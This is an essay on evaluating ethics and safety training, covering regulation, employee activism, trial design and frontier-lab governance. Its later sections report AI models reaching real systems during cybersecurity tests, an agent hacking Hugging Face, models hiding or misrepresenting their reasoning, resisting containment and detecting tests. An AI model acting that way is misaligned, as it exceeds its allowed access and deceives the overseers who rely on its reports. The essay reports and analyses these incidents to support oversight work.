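The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. The researchers who created the review then surveyed applicants, and 58% of respondents said it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All respondents were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging because people often resent compulsory reviews.

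The 58% is based on the applicants' own judgement, and the interval is wide because few of them answered. The study had no comparison group of similar projects without a review, and some applicants may have wanted to seem grateful to the university that funded them. Promises in a grant application are also easy to make. Finding out whether the review changed the research would require comparing each promise with what the team had done two years later.

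Companies could adapt the idea by asking for a short review before a project receives staff or computing time, when the team has little to lose by changing direction. An early review can't replace a later one, because the team can't measure a model's error rates before building it.

### Regulation

Legal requirements seem to be the most effective argument inside companies. One specialist told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer calls something a requirement, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had created teams to document models or reduce unfairness in advertising because of existing or expected laws.

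Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Privacy, the subject of well-established laws, ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Even a law that has not yet taken effect can lead companies to write policies and hire staff. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, familiarity with AI regulation, especially the EU's AI Act, was the factor most strongly associated with familiarity with ethics principles. People could be learning about ethics from laws, or people interested in ethics could be reading about laws.

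These measure attention, knowledge and activity. They don't show that regulated products are less harmful, and the interviewees who praised legal pressure were describing how it helped them win arguments.

The law also tends to crowd out concerns it doesn't cover. A product manager in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and posed no near-term legal risk. Another participant's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until it moved to compliance. The participant felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for its users. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that positions focused on ethical technology fell from 58% of jobs in the field in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while jobs in compliance grew. Some of this may be a change of job title, but compliance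 officers and ethicists might object to different releases.

Companies can also satisfy a vague law without changing much. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and point to earlier research by Lauren Edelman. US laws against discrimination left employers to decide what compliance meant, so employers created policies and procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good conduct. Ari Waldman later described something similar in privacy law. For example, the EU's data protection law lets companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" and leaves them considerable room to decide what those are.

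AI companies in regulated fields may already be doing this. Some of the reviewed studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expert staff to do it. A regulator that asks only whether a test took place would be satisfied, but it would learn much more by asking what the test found and what the company changed as a result. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified.

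### Collective action by employees

A release gate usually checks how a team built a product. It is less useful to an engineer who objects to the customer or thinks the product should not exist. In Widder and colleagues' survey, the most common concern was military use, which 17 of the 115 respondents described.

A company can replace one engineer much more easily than hundreds. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

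This is one of the clearest cases of engineers changing what a company supplied. But the promise depended on Google's willingness to keep it, and Google dropped it in February 2025. By then the company had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

Microsoft employees have had mixed results too. In 2019 a group of them asked the company to cancel a contract worth up to $479 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Employees had been protesting against Microsoft's work with the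 Israeli military for more than a year, and the company had fired several of them. But Microsoft credited the decision to an investigation by the Guardian, which had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The protests may have kept attention on the issue, but it is impossible to say whether they would have succeeded without the Guardian's reporting.

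These well-known cases are a poor guide to how often collective action works, because a petition that fails quietly rarely makes the news. They also come from two very large companies whose employees could attract worldwide attention. Only one of the 21 engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed mentioned trying to organise a union, and he had been doing it alone.

Collective action can also produce only formal changes. A company under pressure can publish principles or set up a committee, and employees may stop protesting before its practices change. Employees who want to affect releases would do better to ask for something they can check, such as the end of a particular contract or a rule that reviewers' objections go to the board.

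## How to test whether a programme works

Suppose a company with 40 product teams offers a one-day workshop on testing models separately for different groups of users. The company is invented, but the steps it should follow would suit most programmes:

1. Name the behaviour. "Engineers take fairness seriously" is too vague to check. "The team fixes serious differences in error rates before launch" is something a team either does or doesn't do.
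2. Find a record of the behaviour that doesn't depend on asking people, such as test logs or the history of changes to a model.
3. Choose a comparison group, preferably by drawing lots to decide which teams take the workshop now and which take it later.
4. Fix the analysis in advance, by writing down which launches will count and what result would be a success.
5. Follow up after several months, when the workshop is no longer fresh and the teams have launched something.

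### How rarely anyone does this

Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. Evaluators of courses in the responsible conduct of research have had longer to develop their methods, but these are also weak. van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, reviewed 162 articles that assessed such courses or developed tests for them. In 112 of these, the authors did not describe their measures as validated, meaning supported by evidence that they give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to. The review found only 15 measures of research practice with any published validation evidence, and the evidence was strong for only 3.

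For all 15 tests, including those three, nobody had reported whether people who took the test twice, with no course in between, got similar scores. An evaluator who sees scores rise after a course therefore can't tell how much they would have changed without it. Only two of the measures cover behaviour, and both rely on what people report. In one, members of a laboratory say how often its head treats them respectfully.

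The Police Registration and Services Board, an Australian public body, summarises a review of how ethics training in general is evaluated, which appears to be the one by Steele and colleagues. The review's main criticism is that evaluators mostly measured participants' reactions instead of their behaviour and decisions. They did not measure outcomes for the organisation, which the board considers most important for most programmes.

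Trainees' reactions to a course have some value as evidence. *How Did You Like This Course?* (2018), which covered 381 ethics trainings, found that satisfaction with a course was strongly associated with performance on outcomes such as knowledge and moral reasoning (*r* = 0.79). But satisfaction with the content had a negative association (*r* = −0.28), so a trainer could reach opposite conclusions by asking slightly different questions, and neither result concerns conduct at work.

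### Choosing a record

Software companies have an advantage over most employers because engineers leave records of their work. None of these records is reliable alone.

| Record | Encouraging change | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found before release | More | The models got worse, or engineers logged more trivial flaws |
| Flaws found after release | Fewer | Fewer people used the product or looked for flaws |
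| Tests run | More | Engineers ran the tests and ignored the results |
| Launches delayed or changed | More | Teams found problems late that they used to fix early |
| Time to fix a flaw | Shorter | Teams fixed the easy flaws and left the hard ones open |
| Concerns raised | More | There was more to be concerned about |

More reported problems may mean better detection, as with the Virginia Tech alumni who reported more misconduct of their own. Suppose that teams found 10 serious flaws before release last year and customers found another 10 afterwards. This year the teams found 18 and customers found 6. The share of known flaws that the teams caught rose from 50% to 75%, though a manager who saw only the rise from 10 to 18 could conclude that the workshop had made things worse.

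That share still leaves out flaws that nobody has found, and one solution is to plant some deliberately. *Evaluations of training programs to improve human resource capacity*, a review of training for health workers who deal with HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, describes three studies that used standardised patients, people who act out the same illness for each worker. The phishing trial used fake emails in much the same way, so the employer knew how many each person had received. A software company could put a known flaw into a test version of each team's model, then count how many teams find it. It would have to warn staff that such exercises happen and make sure that the flaw never reaches a customer.

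Ordinary records need careful handling, as *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) shows. A large software company began giving developers regular feedback on their past coding mistakes. Among 19 developers, defects fell from an average of 0.42 per completed task in the three months before the feedback to 0.34 in the three months after. Goruslu dated each defect by when the developer committed the faulty code, because a defect reported in June may come from code written in January. Defects per hour worked also fell, which makes it less likely that the drop came only from developers completing smaller tasks.

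Mistakes of the kinds that the feedback targeted fell from 0.22 to 0.14 per task, which accounts for the whole decline. Other defects stayed at about 0.20, so a general improvement in the company's software is a less convincing explanation. But if the feedback targeted mistakes that a developer had recently made unusually often, some of those mistakes would have become rarer anyway. Goruslu had no comparison group and treats the result as tentative.

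Any of these records becomes less trustworthy once it is a target. A team can add tests to its record by running them on a tiny dataset, or shorten its time to fix by closing a difficult ticket and opening a new one. The company should keep the trial's results out of performance reviews. People who don't know which teams took the workshop should decide which flaws are serious, and a second person should check a sample. In Goruslu's study, an uninvolved manager classified 55 of the defects without seeing the original labels and chose the same type of failure 85% of the time.

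### Randomising teams

If the company compared its launches before and after the workshop, it might credit the workshop with the effects of a new testing tool that arrived in the same month. If it compared volunteers with everyone else, the difference could come from who chose to volunteer. Random assignment deals with both problems, because both groups get the new tool and no team chooses its own group.

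The company should assign whole teams, not individual engineers, to the workshop or the comparison group. Engineers on a team review each other's code, so someone who took the workshop would probably pass on its lessons to a colleague in the comparison group. A launch is also the work of a whole team, so if only half the team took the workshop, it would be unclear which group the launch should count towards.

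Companies already run trials like this for other purposes. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three that tested whether an early AI coding assistant made developers more productive. Microsoft randomly assigned 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team. Accenture assigned 320 individually. A third, unnamed company gave 3,054 developers access in a random order, team by team. The researchers counted completed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in the companies' own code records, so they didn't have to ask developers whether they felt more productive.

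These trials also had practical problems. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered the assistant signed up in the first two weeks. Later, developers in the comparison group heard about such tools and asked for access, and Microsoft ended the trial early. A further experiment at Accenture was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of its participants.

Some teams assigned to a workshop may not turn up. The company should still include them when it compares the teams it assigned with the teams it didn't. Dropping the absent teams would bring back self-selection, since they may be the ones under most pressure to launch.

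### Introducing the programme in a random order

A company that intends to train everyone can still test whether the training works by randomising the order in which teams receive it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. A company with 40 teams, for example, could randomly divide them into four groups of ten, train nobody in the first quarter, and then train one group at the start of each following quarter. It would compare the ten trained teams with the thirty untrained teams in the second quarter, twenty with twenty in the third, and so on.

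The main danger is that a trend over time will bias the result. More of the later launches come from trained teams, so if models are improving anyway, the workshop will look more effective than it is. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) therefore stresses comparing trained and untrained groups in the same period. Comparing each team with its own past adds information, but only if the analysis adjusts for the trend.

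Hargreaves and colleagues think this design is easiest to justify when an organisation is introducing a programme in phases anyway. They argue that if the main purpose is research, making some groups wait is ethical only when there is real doubt about the benefit. There is plenty of doubt about the benefit of ethics training. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, teams ideally shouldn't know when their turn will come, because they might change their behaviour in advance. In practice, a team needs some notice to free up a day.

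Such a trial can also fail for practical reasons. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a test of a hospital programme to prevent delirium in older patients. The researchers could not draw a valid conclusion about whether the programme worked, because results varied widely between groups, too few patients enrolled and the data were poor. They recommend checking early that the data are available and good enough. A software company can do this before it trains anyone, by trying to calculate last year's figures from its existing records.

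### Fixing the analysis and following up

An evaluator who tests all six records in the table above has about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the workshop does nothing (1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%, if the records are independent). The company should choose one main outcome before the trial and treat the others as background. It should also decide then how to handle teams that merge or split, because reorganisations are common and the choice could affect the result.

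Posting a dated copy of the plan lets others check that nobody changed it afterwards. The public registry entry for the coding-assistant trials reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024) first appeared in October 2024, five months after the trials' listed end date. The entry therefore can't show that the analysis was fixed in advance, though this doesn't mean the analysis was wrong.

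Most of the course evaluations that used before-and-after tests looked only at short-term results. Van Loon and colleagues recommend also checking later, for example after three months, one year or two years. Goruslu chose three-month windows because a single month contained too little work per developer to give a stable figure. Flaws also need to be counted over the same period after each launch, say 90 days, or the newest launches will look the safest. A stepped-wedge trial has no comparison group left once every team has had the workshop, so a company that wants to know whether the effect lasts a year has to keep some teams waiting at least that long.

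### How many launches a trial needs

Suppose teams now fix the serious flaw in 30% of the launches that have one, and the company hopes that the workshop will raise this to 40%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. It also wants to test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if the workshop has no effect. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, then

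launches per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

An arm is one of the two groups in the trial. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power.

This assumes that the launches are independent, but launches from one team tend to be alike because they share a manager, a codebase and a set of habits. Researchers measure this likeness with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if teammates' launches are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are identical. With *n* launches per team and a correlation of *ρ*, the company has to multiply its sample by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. For five launches per team and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The trial then needs about 495 launches per arm, or 99 teams. Larger effects are much easier to detect:

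| Share of serious flaws fixed | Launches per arm if independent | Launches per arm with a correlation of 0.1 | Teams per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 40% | 353 | 495 | 99 |
| From 30% to 50% | 90 | 126 | 26 |
| From 30% to 60% | 39 | 55 | 11 |

Only launches with a serious flaw count towards these totals. If half of all launches have one, each team needs about ten launches to contribute five.

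The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* notes that an American guide to education research suggests this value as a cautious assumption for behavioural outcomes. It may still be too low. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* points out that measures of what staff do vary more between sites than patients' results do, and cites maternity care, where a quarter of such measures had correlations above 0.33. With a correlation of 0.33, the trial would need 164 teams per arm. The company can estimate the correlation from its own past launches and can probably reduce it by adjusting for each team's earlier record, which Rutterford and colleagues consider arguably the most effective adjustment.

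Waiting for more launches from each team reduces the number of teams needed only up to a point. With 20 flawed launches per team instead of 5, the trial would still need 52 teams per arm, and no number of launches would bring that below 36, because later launches from the same team add little new information.

### What one company can learn

With 40 teams, the company would have 20 teams and 100 flawed launches in each arm. If the workshop raised the share of flaws fixed from 30% to 40%, the trial would detect this only about a quarter of the time, so a result that wasn't significant would be weak evidence that the workshop had failed. A significant result would overstate the benefit, because the measured difference would have to be at least 16 percentage points, when the true one is 10. The trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 53% or more, which is a lot to expect from one day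 of training. It would be far too small to detect an effect on harms that are severe but rare, such as a model that contributes to a death.

Measuring a more frequent outcome would help. If each team changes its models 20 times during the trial, the company can check whether an engineer ran the fairness test on each change. With the same 40 teams and the same correlation, it could reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 46% in the share of changes tested. A workshop that teaches people to run a particular test could plausibly achieve that. The company would still not know whether anyone acted on the results, but if trained teams ran no more tests than the others, it would have good reason to redesign the workshop before paying for another round. Planting flaws has a similar advantage because the company decides how many to plant.

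About five companies of this size would have to pool their trials to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of flaws fixed. The coding-assistant trials show the benefit of pooling. The estimated increase in completed pull requests was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. The combined estimate was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. That range is still wide, and the assistant may have helped some companies more than others.

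The companies would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a launch and as a serious flaw, and each would have to assign its own teams at random. Cui and colleagues calculated the combined figure from each company's estimate and its standard error, so the companies would need to share only those two numbers and wouldn't have to show competitors their flaws, which they might be reluctant to do.

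## Training and safety culture in frontier labs

A frontier lab releases only a few major models a year, so it can't evaluate a training programme by comparing hundreds of launches. Its staff also worry about harms that are rarer and more severe than those of a biased hiring model, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Most of the evidence about training at these labs is therefore indirect. Some comes from the rules the labs publish, and some from older industries where mistakes can kill people.

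### What the labs disclose

The labs publish very little about how they train their staff in safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains eight governance commitments, none of which concerns staff training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, mentions staff training only as a protection against employees or contractors who might steal or misuse a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists dangerous capabilities to test for, but not what its engineers learn about them.

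The labs may train their engineers thoroughly without describing the training publicly. The auditor who certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 has presumably seen some evidence of training. But outsiders can't tell how many engineers take a course, how long it lasts or whether it affects a release.

Labs disclose more about who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on whether plans for development and release can go ahead. They also approve the Risk Report that the company publishes on its models every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models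 already create much of the risk.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee can also delay a major release until the company has dealt with safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal governance councils make the decision.

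Safety specialists in these labs therefore mostly advise while senior executives decide, as in the technology companies described earlier. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's lets an individual engineer stop a release.

An engineer can still cite a written rule in an argument. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. People can disagree about what is sufficient, but those who want to launch have to show that the standard has been met.

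GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter. It committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that a highly capable model is safe, and it says it remains free to pause at any time. Under the old rule, an engineer who wanted a pause had to show that a safeguard was missing. Now the engineer would usually also have to make a harder argument, convincing the chief executive that the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks.

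### Channels for raising a concern

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main ways for staff to report safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of a breach promptly, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter.

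According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports made through an earlier version of Anthropic's anonymous channel went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Under the July 2026 policy, staff can choose who receives a report, and a report about the officer must go to at least one board member. This is an improvement, because a board member is less involved in everyday release decisions than another executive.

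But a model can be dangerous even if no one breaks the policy. Suppose an engineer thinks that a test for deception is too easy to pass. If the company ran the test and reported the result accurately, there is no breach to report. The engineer would have to use the general forum or talk to a manager. Anthropic also shows its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and expects them to object if the public version is misleading. They can do this better than most whistleblowers because they can compare the two versions.

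OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns and contractors, and separates misconduct from concerns about AI safety. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, such as an intentional breach of a safety policy, within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days.

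The process for a safety concern is weaker. OpenAI's compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI specifies that this review is not "a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. If an engineer reports that a model can deceive its testers, and leadership already knew this when it approved the launch, the compliance team can close the matter without changing anything.

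This is partly reasonable, because experts disagree about AI risks and a compliance officer can't settle a technical dispute. But it means the channel is designed to get a concern heard, which is only one step towards changing a release. Neither company commits in its policy to publishing how many concerns staff raise or how many lead to a change.

### Laws and outside ratings

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

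SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may fall outside it, even if they are the first to notice a problem. Other whistleblower laws may still apply, and OpenAI's internal policy covers everyone who works for the company. But a lab that relied only on SB 53 would protect its safety specialists better than the much larger group of employees those specialists depend on for information.

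The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses culture more directly, with a measure in its safety chapter on promoting a "healthy risk culture". Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Possible indicators of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. Another is that people use the reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on what they report.

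The last of these indicators would be good evidence if a lab published the figures. But the Code offers the indicators as examples, so a signatory doesn't have to use all of them. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, includes no survey results or count of staff reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade the labs. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, got grades in the D range. The grades are more useful for comparing what companies are willing to disclose than for judging their culture. The panel works mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy even if its employees are afraid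 to use it.

### Safety training and accidents in other industries

Researchers have studied safety training for decades in workplaces such as factories, farms and hospitals. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) pooled 95 studies of nearly 21,000 workers. For lectures, videos and pamphlets, the average effect on knowledge was *d* = 0.55. For methods with more participation, such as exercises with feedback, it was 0.74. For hands-on practice and behavioural modelling, in which workers watch someone do a task correctly and then try it themselves, it was 1.46. Accidents and illnesses also tended to fall more with the more engaging methods.

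*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomised trials and found 22. They gave strong evidence that training improves what workers do, such as how they lift loads or use protective equipment, but not enough evidence that it reduces injuries and illnesses. The reviewers warned employers not to expect large effects on health.

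The two reviews differ partly because most studies in the first did not assign workers at random. Injuries are also rare enough that a small trial can easily miss a real reduction. Together, the reviews support practical training as a way to change how people work, but leave its effect on accidents uncertain. *The Dread Factor* (2011), a later analysis led by Burke, found that engaging methods had a clear advantage when the hazard was severe but little when it was mild. That is a point in favour of realistic exercises at a lab, whose worst hazards are very severe.

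Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) examined safety climate in *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies. Safety climate is workers' view of how much their employer really values safety. Groups that shared a favourable view had fewer accidents, with a correlation of −0.39, compared with −0.14 for individual workers' own views. Knowledge and motivation were the factors most closely linked to safe behaviour, but the group's climate was most closely linked to accidents.

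A correlation of −0.39 means that safety climate is associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents (0.39² ≈ 0.15). It doesn't show that a better climate would prevent them. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues found that injuries predicted climate better than the reverse. Workers who see a colleague get hurt may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't care about safety.

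Even so, the pattern suggests that a lab should pay attention to what a whole team expects to happen if someone asks for a delay. An engineer who has just finished an excellent course may say nothing if everyone else on the team knows that the last person who asked for a delay was overruled and then passed over for promotion.

### Where the comparison fails

A frontier lab can't track its safety by counting catastrophes the way a construction company with thousands of workers can count falls every month and check whether they become rarer. If a lab goes five years without a catastrophe, it may have been careful, or its models may not yet have been capable of causing one.

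A lab can count near misses instead, but a more careful lab may report more of them, just as more observant engineers may report more flaws. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, with their safeguards deliberately turned off. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was set up incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident a few days later.

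People also disagree about what these incidents mean, whereas builders rarely dispute whether an injury was an accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint that the company had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim the company later backed away from.

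Relying on easily counted measures can also hide a larger danger. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its falling personal injury rate for a sign that its refineries were safe. A lab could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by how many offensive answers its chatbot gave, because that number doesn't measure whether a model can deceive its testers.

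Safety training is harder at a lab than on a building site for two other reasons. Builders learn procedures that are known to work, such as clipping a harness to an anchor, but AI researchers have no agreed procedure for making a highly capable model safe. Builders also protect themselves by following the rules, while an engineer who skips a test mostly puts other people at risk, and may gain from an earlier launch if they are paid partly in company shares.

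The comparison works better for routine operations. Checking that a test environment has no internet connection is much like checking that a valve is closed. A lab can train people to do it, name the person responsible and count how often someone forgets.

### Whether staff concern changes a release

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team. It had released GPT-4o, its main new model that year, a few days before Leike's post, and it did not withdraw the model.

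Some of OpenAI's rules changed that month. The company announced the board committee that can now delay a release. After Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, OpenAI dropped that condition. Anthropic now promises in its policy that agreements with employees will not stop them from raising safety concerns. The public row therefore seems to have made it easier for people to speak, though Leike's part in this is hard to separate from Vox's. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor, as the scrupulous advisers who left Wells Fargo went to its competitors.

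By November 2026 the doubts had spread well beyond one team. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people described the debates and said that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Some people thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

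OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic said, for example, that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

Neither reply attributes a decision to staff concern. The anonymous sources also can't show what share of employees agree with them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. Still, so many similar accounts from inside both companies are hard to dismiss as the complaints of a few.

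The clearest changes in 2026 followed incidents. In July an OpenAI agent being tested hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which surprised OpenAI's staff. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), which also reported that the company had delayed a model release, citing a safety review. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, to improve safety.

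Staff may have influenced these decisions. An executive who has heard a warning for months may react faster when the predicted incident happens, much as the crane company described earlier investigated a fault once accidents were in the news. But without records of who warned whom, outsiders can't tell whether a company listened to its engineers or reacted to bad publicity.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company by listing decisions that cost it money, including delaying its Mythos model and blocking many biology-related requests. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the labs, accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. He describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

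The Axios report also points to an obstacle that mattered less in ordinary companies, which is that researchers have not found a way to control the most advanced models. In ordinary companies, engineers either missed a flaw or couldn't persuade a manager to fix it. In the frontier labs, employees have noticed the problem and some of their leaders openly share their worry. A course can't teach a method that doesn't exist, but it could teach engineers to recognise when a safety test no longer means much, for example because the model can detect that it is being tested. What happens after that still depends on whether the lab is willing to delay a release.

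The model that hacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a ban on public release would not remove the risk. Labs also use unreleased models for their own research. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in only some cases. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but staff may already be using the model by then. Until the analysis is published, employees may be the only people who know enough to object. Reporting channels and stopping rules therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as public launches.

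### What an outside reviewer could verify

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the company's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

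The reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, which led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review, since someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression.

The review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could assess the company's reasoning, but they couldn't tell from the report whether engineers follow the procedures in it or what happens to someone who objects to a launch. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

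Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results appeared five days later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators saw much more than the public could, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

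Cotra worries that better access won't be enough, because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. That is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but less so for judging how a company treats its staff. An evaluator with access to internal records could pick 20 safety concerns at random, interview the people who raised them and find out what the company did. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the review covers procedures, not results, so it would have the same weakness as counting completed surgical checklists.

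### Code that engineers review but did not write

AI agents now write much of the code at frontier labs. One criticism that Mowshowitz discusses is that Claude already leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic and that Amodei considers this ordinary business. Much ethics and safety training assumes that engineers make the decisions in the code themselves, but increasingly they have to find the flaws in decisions that a model has made.

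*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

This is better than many people would have expected, but it doesn't show that reviewers are coping. If the share of reverted changes stayed the same while the total doubled, the number of reverted changes per developer roughly doubled too. People also revert a change only when they notice something wrong. They would notice a website crash within minutes, but a change that removes one language from a safety test could go unnoticed for a year.

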